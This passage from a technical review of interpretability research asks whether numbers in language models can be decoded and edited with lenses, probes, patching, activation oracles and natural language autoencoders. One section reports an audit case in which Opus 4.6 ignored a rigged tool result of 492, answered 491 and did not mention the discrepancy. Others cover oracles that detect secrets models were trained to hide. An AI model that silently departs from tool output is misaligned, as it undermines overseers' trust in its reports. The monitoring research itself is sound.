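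Huginn is a poor model for settling the question because it answered only 19 per cent of these questions correctly, so there may have been no dependable two-step calculation to find. A lens can still work on a model that repeats the same layers. In one of the small looped transformers that Liang and colleagues trained, the logit lens read the current step of a chain of lookups with perfect accuracy, even on chains longer than any in training. But those steps were entities in an artificial knowledge graph, which was all the model had learned.

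### What counts as reading a number

Different criteria can make the same activations look readable or unreadable. The results for DeepSeek V3's equations show this well, because Brauer and colleagues report the rank of every number in the chain. The table gives the share of prompts in which each one was high enough among the number tokens:

| Number in the chain | Example | First (%) | Top two (%) | Top ten (%) |
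|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | 50 | 0 | 2 | 51 |
| First product | 100 | 3 | 11 | 64 |
| Middle value | 79 | 55 | 82 | 97 |
| Second product | 158 | 30 | 61 | 93 |
| Answer | 129 | 6 | 22 | 80 |

If a number counts as readable when it ranks in the top ten, the middle value is almost always readable, and even the stated number is readable half the time. If it must rank first, the middle value is readable in about half the prompts and the stated number in none. A figure of 60 per cent could therefore describe a strong or a weak reading, depending on the criterion.

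Results also depend on which tokens are ranked. The Claude experiments required a number to come first in the whole vocabulary, which is harder than coming first among numbers. But they accepted a hit at any layer and position, whereas Brauer and colleagues combined all layers and positions into one list per prompt. Ranking only numbers assumes that the model is working with a number and cannot test this, because some number will always come first.

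Searching many layers can produce high success rates by chance. Suppose a lens listed ten random numbers below 100 at each of 12 layers. The correct number would appear in any given list 10 per cent of the time, but in at least one of the 12 lists 72 per cent of the time. Real lists are neither random nor independent from layer to layer, so this is not an estimate for any of the studies, but a top-ten result still needs a baseline, such as how often the correct number appears in lists from other prompts. DeepSeek V3's middle value was in the top five for 94.8 per cent of lists from its own prompt, compared with 1.3 per cent of lists from other prompts.

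It is also easy to see number tokens in a readout and wrongly conclude that the value is readable. Baeumel and colleagues found that after the attention part of four early and middle layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, the logit lens put 87 to 99 per cent of its probability on number tokens, but the numbers came reasonably close to the correct sum only around layer 28. Huginn's top five tokens were also often digits, but not necessarily the right ones.

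### Which numbers become readable

Whether a number is calculated or stated doesn't fully explain whether it is readable. The equations seem to show that models make calculated numbers readable and leave stated ones where they are, since the middle value was in the top two 82 per cent of the time and the stated number 2 per cent. But the first product is also calculated, and it was in the top two only 11 per cent of the time. And when the lens missed the fact in questions like the one about Mozart, the number it most often ranked first was the stated one, such as 93.

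A better explanation may be how long the model needs the number. In the equations, it needs 50 only to get 100, and 100 only to get 79, so it may have finished with both before the layers and positions that the pipeline reads. In the Mozart question, the model has to keep 93 until it has recalled his age. The researchers did not test this directly, but could by adding steps that require the model to use the stated number again later.

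The choice of position also has a large effect, because much of the filler contains little information about any given number. The effect of model size is harder to judge. The clearest readings come from very large models, and in Claude they improve with size, but larger models are also better at arithmetic. Size alone also does not ensure that a model uses filler to calculate. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, for example, gained a little from filler on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

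All the target values in the filler experiments were whole numbers of at most three digits. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, so their results do not extend to long numbers or to rough quantities that no token expresses.

The 48 failed swaps are hard to explain on this view. Swapping country names usually worked, even though the prompt also stated them and the model needed them for only one step. Being stated in the prompt therefore cannot by itself explain why the number swaps failed. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the editing, one could ask the same four questions about a number that the model has to work out first, for example by replacing *seven* with "the number of days in a week". If the loading rose and the swaps began to work, the original failures would have come largely from the choice of prompts. If the number became readable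 but the swaps still failed, the problem would lie in the editing.

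## Whether changing a decoded number changes the answer

A researcher can read a number correctly from an activation, edit it, and still get the same answer from the model. If dedicated circuits do the calculating, the readable number may be a by-product that no later step uses. If models store numbers in a shape that token vectors don't capture, the model uses the number, but the edit changed the activation in the wrong direction. If the failures come from the tests, editing the number should change the answer whenever the model needs that number for its next step.

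Carries in written addition make a good test case because a carry is always 0 or 1, its correct value is known, and changing it changes the answer in exactly one way.

### Carries in Olmo-3

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton tried to change carries inside Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model whose developers have published copies from successive stages of training. Dalton compared the effects of interventions on two of these copies. The first had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. The second was the final model, which was also trained on preferred answers and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The models added numbers with 2, 4 or 6 digits, mostly working step by step in writing.

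Counting columns from the right, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that enters it. Then

$$r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad y_i = r_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor r_i/10 \rfloor$$

where $r_i$ is the column's total, $y_i$ the digit to write and $c_{i+1}$ the carry that leaves the column. Dalton trained linear probes for the carries and the digits. The table gives their accuracy on new problems, averaged over all layers, next to the score for always guessing the commonest value:

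| Target | Position | Guessing (%) | SFT copy (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in | End of the prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Carry in | Two thirds through the working | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Carry in | Digits of the answer | 57.0 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Carry out | End of the prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Digit to write | End of the prompt | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

These probes decode the carries only modestly well and the digits not at all. Each probe had at most 192 training problems for an activation with 4,096 entries, so better probes might well decode more.

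Even a perfect score would not prove that the model had worked out a carry, because a probe can calculate one from the digits, just as it can add two operands. The carry out of column $i$ is 1 exactly when

$$\sum_{j=0}^{i} 10^j (a_j + b_j) \ge 10^{i+1}$$

This is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, which is just what a linear probe computes.

### One digit and nothing else

For the main interventions, Dalton built pairs of four-digit addition problems in which a different carry should change only one digit of the answer. In 2314 + 1523 = 3837, for example, the units give 4 + 3 = 7 with no carry, and the tens give 1 + 2 = 3. If the model continued as though a carry of 1 had entered the tens column, it would write 4 there and answer 3847. The new carry comes from a partner problem whose units are, say, 8 + 9 = 17. The model writes 7 in the units column of both answers, so the edit should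 not change that digit.

Only 3847 counts as success. An answer of 3837 means the edit did nothing, and 3857 or 4847 means it disturbed the calculation. Dalton left out problems like 2384 + 1513 = 3897, where an extra carry would turn nine tens into ten and also change the hundreds, giving 3907.

Checking whether an edit produces the intended answer is a much stricter test than checking whether the answer changed. Replacing the tens digit with a different digit at random would change the answer every time but produce the intended answer only one time in nine.

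The mildest intervention was steering. If $u$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average projections onto it for problems without and with a carry, the edit is

$$h' = h + \left(\mu_{1-c} - h^\top u\right)u$$

The edit sets the activation's projection to the value typical of the opposite carry. Dalton applied it at one token and one layer at a time, on 73 problems that both copies had answered correctly. The measure here was lenient, since any increase in the model's preference for the new answer would have counted. Relative to random edits of the same size, the edit changed the log-probability preference by 0.004 in the SFT copy and −0.002 in the final model. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

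The probe's direction may have been the wrong one. Distributed alignment search avoids this problem by training the edit itself. It is trained to rotate the activation space and select part of it so that swapping that part between two problems exchanges their carries. After training on 1,024 pairs, the swapped part took up about half of all dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6 per cent) in the SFT copy and eight pairs (12.5 per cent) in the final model.

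The swap failed differently in the two copies. In the SFT copy, it changed the intended digit in one pair but disturbed other digits in more than a third of pairs. In the final model, it mostly had no effect. It changed the intended digit in nine pairs, and the whole answer matched the prediction in eight of them, so the swap may have changed something like a carry in a few cases.

Activation patching copies whole activations, so it needs no direction. After a search on 16 problems, Dalton chose to patch the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, at layer 27. The model did not give the predicted answer in any of 64 new pairs, and on average the patch did not raise the score of the intended digit. A wrong direction can't explain this result. The model did not need whatever information about the carry those positions held at layer 27.

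Results were more encouraging in a smaller test that used the models' own written working. Patching at the same layer raised the odds of the intended digit by roughly a quarter to a half, but had a much weaker effect on the complete answer. Dalton treats the test as exploratory because it covered only 15 pairs.

Written numbers had far more influence. On ten problems that both copies could solve without any working, the SFT copy's working ended in a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both copies that faulty working, the SFT copy repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model seven times.

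### The word *carry* and its value

Dalton also applied the J-lens where the models were about to write a carry, such as in the step "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". Just before the 1, the five highest-ranked tokens at layer 23 were all variants of the word *carry*, while the token 1 ranked 82nd with a probability of 0.06 per cent. Just before the result, 9 ranked first with a probability of 85 per cent.

Across 30 such places, the median rank of the carry's value was between 1.5 and 2, depending on the training stage. The other examples therefore don't support the conclusion that the model represents the idea of a carry but not its value. However, the value is the next word in the text, so a high rank may show only that the model is about to write it.

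The ranks also depend heavily on which model's output matrix and final rescaling are used. The figures above use those of the base model, which the lens also came from, before any of the later training stages. When each copy's own output matrix and rescaling were used instead, the median rank worsened to 1,136 for the SFT copy and 49,591 for the final model. The activations were the same in both cases, so a researcher could have called the carry easy to read or completely hidden, depending on this choice.

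Just before the result in the step "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens ranked 14, the total without the carry, above 15 at every training stage, but the text still continued with 15.

Even with a perfect reading, swapping the J-lens vectors for 1 and 0 at every position could change the digits being added as well as the carry. This is because the same token 1 stands for a carry of 1, the digit 1 in a column and the number 1 anywhere else.

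### Digits that change without their carry

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues had more success changing single digits of a sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, they looked for groups of MLP neurons, with each group handling one column of digits. They scored every neuron by how well its activation separates problems according to the digits added in that column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units group, because all three sums require 7 + 1.

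They then transplanted one group's activations from another problem. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the original and 261 + 512 = 773 as the donor, a transplant into the units group should produce 573, the original answer with the donor's last digit. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which the model gave exactly the intended mixture:

| Model | Operation | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
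| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

These rates are high given that the other two digits had to stay unchanged. They are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several cut-offs for group membership and reported the best one for each group. The edits were also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the addition groups. Edits this large are hard to compare with a swap along two token vectors, but the results show that a model's answer can follow an edited digit.

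None of these problems involved a carry. A further test on Llama 3 8B used 347 + 415, whose units add to 7 + 5 = 12, as the donor for 347 + 231. Taking over only the 2 would give 572, while also carrying the 1 to the tens would give 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The same happened in the tens column with 347 + 482 as the donor, where 4 + 8 = 12. The probability of 528 rose more than that of 628.

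So the edit changed the digit but not the quantity. If the model had treated the units as 7 + 5 throughout, it would have added 347 and 235 to get 582. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries. Their selection method could also have produced this result, because they chose the neurons using only problems without carries. Neurons that pass a carry to the next column would have had no carry to pass in those problems, so the method could easily have missed them.

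The groups for addition and subtraction shared few neurons, with an overlap of 9 to 20 per cent among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, depending on the column. An edit that works for addition may therefore do little for subtraction. The small overlap is consistent with each operation having its own circuit, although different neurons could still take their input from the same stored number.

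### Repairing a wrong answer

The most successful intervention on arithmetic, by Naganna and colleagues, corrected nearly every mistake it targeted. They found that Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code, and they collected calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. These cases are common in multiplication, where Llama-3-8B answered 97 per cent of the problems correctly when they were written as code but only 75 per cent when they were written as equations.

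Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the last token of the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B. This held for transfers from code to equations and from word problems to equations. For multiplication, the method corrected 80 to 85 per cent of failures. Transplanting the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none, so the effect depends on which neurons are used.

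Naganna and colleagues could repair a sum using a few dozen neurons per layer, while Dalton could not change a carry by copying eight whole activations. These results are compatible because Naganna and colleagues were restoring the correct answer to the prompt, whereas Dalton was trying to install a value that contradicted it.

Suppose that an edit adds $p$ to the score of the answer it targets. In a failed run, the target is the right answer, which scores $g$ below the model's choice, so the edit succeeds if $p > g$. In a successful run, the target is an alternative chosen by the researcher, which scores $L$ below the right answer, so the edit succeeds only if $p > L$. $g$ may be small, since Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker when the model made a mistake. $L$ may be large, because every part of the model that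 the edit doesn't change still uses the original numbers. With the made-up values $g = 0.5$ and $L = 4$, an edit with $p = 2$ would correct the mistake but would not make the model give the alternative.

The transplant may also copy over a finished answer. It covers layers 16 onwards, and a linear probe can read the answer at the last token from about layer 19. Some of the transplanted neurons therefore write the answer itself, and the model has nothing left to calculate. A carry, by contrast, has to affect a later step before it shows up in the answer.

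To make the two tests comparable, one could take the activations from a problem with different numbers and count how often the model gives that problem's answer. Naganna and colleagues use activations from such problems as a control, but they score every run by whether the model again gives the right answer to the original problem. *Modular Arithmetic* comes closer to the harder test. Its results for addition in Llama 3 8B, between 33 and 68.5 per cent, are well below 97 per cent even though it edited many more neurons.

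### Why an edit can fail

In Dalton's experiments, the carry was often available in more than one place. For distributed alignment search, the model continued a prepared partial solution. The line for each finished column stated the carry it produced, and another sentence then repeated it. The search selected a position after both statements, just before the next column. A swap there leaves both statements in the text, where later tokens can still attend to them.

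Another experiment by Dalton suggests that the models do fall back on such copies. Dalton blocked a model's attention to parts of its own working while the model continued writing. Blocking the statement that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random statement. When Dalton also blocked the statement before it, which usually produced the carry, the final model's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent. Blocking a random pair of statements reduced it to 78.6 per cent. Some of the damage was unrelated to the carry, since other digits also changed and some answers never finished.

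Even without a written carry, the model can work from the original numbers. On a set of 100 shorter additions with no written working, the SFT copy answered 99 per cent correctly and the final model 98 per cent.

An edit can also come too late, as some word swaps did. By layer 27 of 32, the old carry has had most of the network's layers in which to influence later tokens. Steering covered only two layers and distributed alignment search only four, so both could miss a carry that the model uses at a layer between those tested.

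A model might also spread a carry over many tokens, layers or neurons, so that no single edit changes enough of it. Dalton considers both this and a nonlinear code possible. But the kind of curvature found in number codes is unlikely to be the cause here. Suppose the model stored a column's total, from 0 to 19, on the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Switching the carry while keeping the digit means adding ten, as in going from 7 to 17. This doesn't change the position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. On the period-100 circle it is a turn of 36 degrees, and the direction of that step varies by only about 32 degrees between the starting points 0 and 9. One average direction would be within about 16 degrees of every step and capture at least 96 per cent of it, so a straight edit should work almost as well as a curved one.

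Finally, the model may not use carries at all. Anthropic's researchers traced two pathways for 36 + 59, one that estimated the sum roughly and one that computed its last digit. Together they gave 95 without a carrying step. If Olmo-3 adds in a similar way, a probe could still predict the carry from the digits, but there would be no internal carry to edit. The strict test would then fail however good the intervention was, because it is based on the method people learn at school.

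Most of these causes could make an edit fail under any of the three views. For example, copies in the text would make an edit fail whether the model stored the carry along its token's vector, on a curve or in a dedicated circuit. The failed carry edits are therefore weak evidence about how models represent numbers, and a test to decide between the views has to control for the other causes.

### Splitting a number's probe

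Gurnee and colleagues devised such a test for the unstated intermediates in two-step questions. For an intermediate like *China*, they collected prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average over all intermediates, which gave them a probe for *China* without using the J-lens. They then split the probe into a J-space part, made up of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance.

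Swapping the J-space parts of two intermediates changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, about the same as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping the remainders did so in 28 per cent. But the remainder could have worked indirectly, if later layers detected France in it and wrote *France* back into the J-space. To prevent this, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant J-space coordinates, holding them at their values from an unedited run. The success rate for swapping the remainders then fell to 6 per cent.

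The same test would work for numbers. A probe for 7 could come from prompts about the days in a week, the colours of the rainbow and the dwarfs in *Snow White*. The test question might ask for three times the number of days in a week, and a swap from 7 to 8 should then change 21 to 24. The three views predict different results:

| View | Routine calculation | Unfamiliar use of the number |
|---|---|---|
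| Dedicated circuits | Only the remainder changes the answer, even with clamping | The J-space part changes the answer |
| A shape that token vectors miss | Only the remainder changes the answer, even with clamping | Only the remainder changes the answer, even with clamping |
| Flaws in the tests | The J-space part changes the answer about as often as for words | The J-space part changes the answer about as often as for words |

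Routine calculations alone could not separate dedicated circuits from a missed shape, unless they showed whether one remainder works across several different tasks.

Edits using parts of the probe can be interpreted only if an edit using the whole probe changes the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have another copy of the number, or the edit may be at the wrong layer. All edits should be the same size, and the clamp has to cover every token through which the number could return, such as 8, *eight* and perhaps their neighbours.

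Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words and character counts using J-lens vectors alone, so their swaps cover only the J-space half of this test. For character counts, the results favour dedicated circuits, because the swaps changed Claude's answers about the count but not its line breaks. The other half of the test would be to swap the remainder of a count's probe, with the number tokens clamped, and see whether Claude breaks the line in a different place.

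## Whether models trained to describe activations get numbers right

Some newer tools for reading activations are language models that describe an activation in sentences. A sentence can include a number of any length and describe what the model is doing with it, whereas a ranked list of tokens cannot show that 123 comes before 456, and a probe returns only the quantity it was trained to find. But a sentence can also contain a wrong number that looks as convincing as the right one, and the main studies of these tools have not measured how often that happens.

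### Answering questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as whether a review is positive. Near the start of the oracle's own network, they added the activations at the placeholders. If $r$ is what the oracle holds at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation under study, the result is

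$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Only the direction of $v$ gets through, because the formula rescales it to the length of $r$.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. The first were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to take. The second were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle had to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations in the original text. It was trained to give the expected answer a high probability.

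This training may do little to teach an oracle exact quantities, but Karvonen and colleagues' main tests do not address that hypothesis. Yes-or-no answers and descriptions of tone rarely contain figures. The third task requires them when the surrounding text has a number, but a wrong digit may make only one token out of 20 wrong. Those numbers also appear in the text, unlike an intermediate result such as the 21 in "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =".

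Oracles can report some things that don't appear in any text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without naming it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The other three main tests were about the user's gender, hidden instructions and harmful fine-tuning data, so none measured accuracy on numbers.

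### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to minimise

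$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Both start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, the verbalizer produced nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the activation can be closely reconstructed. The reconstructions captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent in the finished NLAs.

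Training with this objective favours any description that the reconstructor can use to lower its error, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains, so a description need not be true. A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

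### How much an exact number is worth

A rough calculation suggests why an NLA might get numbers wrong. Suppose that a number accounts for a share $q$ of the activation's variance and that the model stores it on four equal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Let $u_n$ be the code for $n$, scaled to length 1. If the description gives $m$ instead of $n$ and the reconstructor takes it at face value, the additional error is

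$$q\,\lVert u_n - u_m\rVert^2 = 2q\,(1 - u_n \cdot u_m)$$

If the description gives no number, the reconstructor's error is lowest when it outputs the average code, which is the centre of every circle. That error is $q$.

| Number in the description | Additional error |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Wrong by 10 | 0.10$q$ |
| None | $q$ |
| Wrong by 1 | 1.44$q$ |

Under these assumptions, a description that gets the number wrong by 1 scores worse than one with no number, while an error of 10 lowers the score very little. If the model stored the number only as a position on a smooth scale, an error of 1 would also lower the score very little.

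The effect may also be small. If $q$ were 1 per cent (an invented figure), including the exact number could improve the reconstruction by only one percentage point over leaving it out, in a system that still misses 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. A sentence about the topic of the text could easily improve it more. If the stated numbers are often wrong, the reconstructor can also learn to give them less weight, so wrong numbers do less damage to the reconstruction.

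Researchers could test whether a description gets a number right by changing that number and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in which they removed whole claims. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was noisy, and they did not report claims about numbers separately.

### False details

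Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the text the model had read and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. That share stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA referred to a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

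The analysis sorts claims by how specific they are and has no category for numbers. Numbers probably do worse than average, since an exact figure is a very specific claim, but this is an inference. A description that names the wrong chronicle still shows a researcher that the text is about Korean history, but one that gives 492 for 491 is no use to a researcher who needs the exact number. Later work has also tested categories. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether descriptions reveal an essay writer's native language.

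A tool for reading activations may report what a quantity means but leave out the quantity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Later in the message, the J-lens listed *unsafe* and *dangerous*. With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it listed *safe*. They also applied an oracle lens, which is related to the NLA and describes an activation in a set of short phrases. One phrase called the dosage toxic. These readings would be useful to someone monitoring the model, but they do not give the dose.

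The oracle lens may produce fewer false details than an NLA. Its reconstructor is trained in advance and then frozen, so it cannot adapt to false details in the verbalizer's output. This also makes the reconstruction less complete. It captured 31 per cent of the variance, by a somewhat different measure.

One informal test on code bugs gives weak evidence that models trained to describe activations in sentences have trouble with values. In the oracle-lens eval suite's *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026), such a model described a single activation from Qwen3.6-27B, taken after Qwen had processed faulty code. The descriptions scored 0.17 on "categorical" bugs and 0.00 on "value-class" bugs. This interpretation assumes that "value-class" bugs are ones that produce a wrong value.

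### When an oracle leaves something out

An oracle can fail to report information that has reached its own activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as *leaf* or *moon* secret, then trained oracles on activations from these copies. They thought an oracle trained on a model with a particular secret might become especially good at finding that secret.

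Oracles were worst at naming a secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. On models fine-tuned purely to give hints, these oracles named the word only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94 per cent for one trained on the original Qwen3-8B. Linear probes could still recover the word from inside the oracle, so the failure came when the oracle had to output it.

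The hidden concepts were all words, but the result also affects how to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a number. Probes can read the answer to a simple sum almost perfectly, so an oracle that doesn't mention the answer may have failed to report a number that was there. When Bersia and Gaintseva also accepted words closely associated with the secret word, the lowest score rose from 35 to 51 per cent. Nearly right numbers shouldn't get the same credit when the question is which exact value the model holds.

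*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent test on safety tasks, found that oracles' answers were vague and difficult to evaluate. For example, an oracle asked about a calculation could reply that the model is working out an intermediate result, which would be true but of little use.

### Confidence in an answer

Oracles would be easier to use if researchers could tell when to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles that were right 17 to 65 per cent of the time. A measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.

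Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one example, it gave 100 per cent for both a correct answer and a wrong one. A much better measure was how often the most common answer appeared in 20 samples, which was 75 per cent for the correct answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

When the possible answers were known, forced choice worked best. It calculates the probability $p(a)$ that the oracle gives each candidate $a$ and divides by the total for all candidates:

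$$c(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_b p(b)}$$

This more than doubled accuracy on some oracles. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, generic words like *secret* take probability away from the right answer.

Forced choice should suit carries and single digits, which have few possible values. But like a ranking of number tokens alone, it always gives a top answer, so it needs the same comparison with unrelated prompts. Accuracy also depends on the layer. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 41 per cent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, and 6 per cent with activations from the middle.

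### Editing a description

Researchers can also use NLAs to change an activation. They edit the description, pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was writing a couplet that would normally end in *rabbit*. When they replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, the model ended the couplet with *mouse* or *house* instead, but only about half the time.

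They also changed which numbers the model chose. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely than steering with a random vector did. The setup was fragile, and they could not reproduce the model's original behaviour on the public version of Opus 4.6.

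This edit changed the model's choice between odd and even numbers without changing a number it was calculating with. A direct test would be to replace 21 with 22 in a description and check whether the answer changes to match. Even if it did, this would not show that the original description was accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor produces the state of a network that has read a description, which is different from the state the description is about.

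### A tool that returned 492

The clearest numerical example comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. They mentioned deception and something being incorrect only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

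A mention of 492 would be weak evidence, because the tool's output contained that number and NLAs sometimes copy from the text. A mention of 491 before the model had written it is more informative, although the verbalizer might do the sum itself, as a probe can.

The auditors therefore checked this account with an attribution graph, the kind of map that Anthropic's researchers had used to trace 36 + 59. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output. This supports the account that the model calculated its answer in advance, and it confirms the last two digits independently of the NLA. However, a single case can't establish an accuracy rate.

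### An answer of 24 that came out as 48

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written working kept reaching 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers and used an NLA to investigate.

Once the model has written both 24 and 48, a description of its activations can include them simply because they are in the text. Finding 48 in an activation before the model first writes it would be better evidence that the model had memorised the answer, especially if its working up to that point led to 24.

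Either case could be used to compare readers, but only if the expected answers come from an independent source. A benchmark that takes them from the NLA's descriptions scores every other reader by its agreement with the NLA, so an oracle that correctly contradicted the NLA would be marked wrong. The attribution graph avoids this problem for part of the 491 case. Brauer and colleagues' chains of equations would avoid it entirely, because the arithmetic determines the middle value that an oracle, an NLA or a lens should find.

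## What can be claimed about reasoning that involves quantities

Accurate readings of some numbers do not justify a general statement such as "this method reveals the model's intermediate reasoning". That can be too broad even for a single calculation. Gurnee and colleagues mapped how Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves "(4+17)*2+7=", using J-lens vectors as the parts of the map. They then tested the map by swapping numbers and words at every token position in the upper half of the network:

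| Part of the calculation | Visible in the map | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 17 | Only 17 | Almost none |
| First sum, 21 | Yes | Swapping in 63 gives 133 |
| Multiplication by 2 | As *doubled*, not as 2 | Swapping in *tripled* gives 70 |
| Product, 42 | Yes | Swapping in 63 gives 70 |
| 7 | No | The new answer becomes likelier, but 49 stays on top |

The model calculates with the intermediate results, 21 and 42. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70 (63 + 7). But replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the answer also came from parts of the activations that the map has no names for. The J-lens therefore showed the results of the steps, but not how the model did the first addition.

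Even the results were less clear than they appear in the table. The part of the map labelled 21 combined several J-lens vectors, including those for *twent*, 26 and 29, so someone who didn't already know the right number might not have labelled it 21.

### How the test questions shape the claim

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, which covered two-step facts, associations, different languages, the order of operations, rhymes and typos. They knew the intermediate for each prompt in advance, looked for it at one chosen token position, and counted it as found if it ranked high enough at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets.

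The comparison also uses only intermediates that are single tokens. This is reasonable because the three lenses can only output single tokens, but it means the scores don't measure how often a lens would identify whatever intermediate a model is computing. The restriction is severe for numbers, since it leaves only 0 to 9 in a model that splits numbers into single digits.

The benchmark for changing intermediates has similar limits. It consists of 50 two-step factual prompts like the one about the animal that spins webs. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

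They also ruled out that the swap simply inserts the new answer. If the vector for *ant* contained some of the vector for 6, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers.

With only 50 prompts, a result of 70 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 56 to 81 per cent. The larger problem is that the swap in the web-spinning example replaces one animal with another, even though the answer is a number. Success on such prompts shows that researchers can change a fact the answer depends on, but not that they can change a number the model is calculating with.

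An average over several kinds of content also depends on how many of each kind the test includes. If $w_c$ is the share of trials with content of type $c$ and $p_c$ is the success rate for that type, then

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

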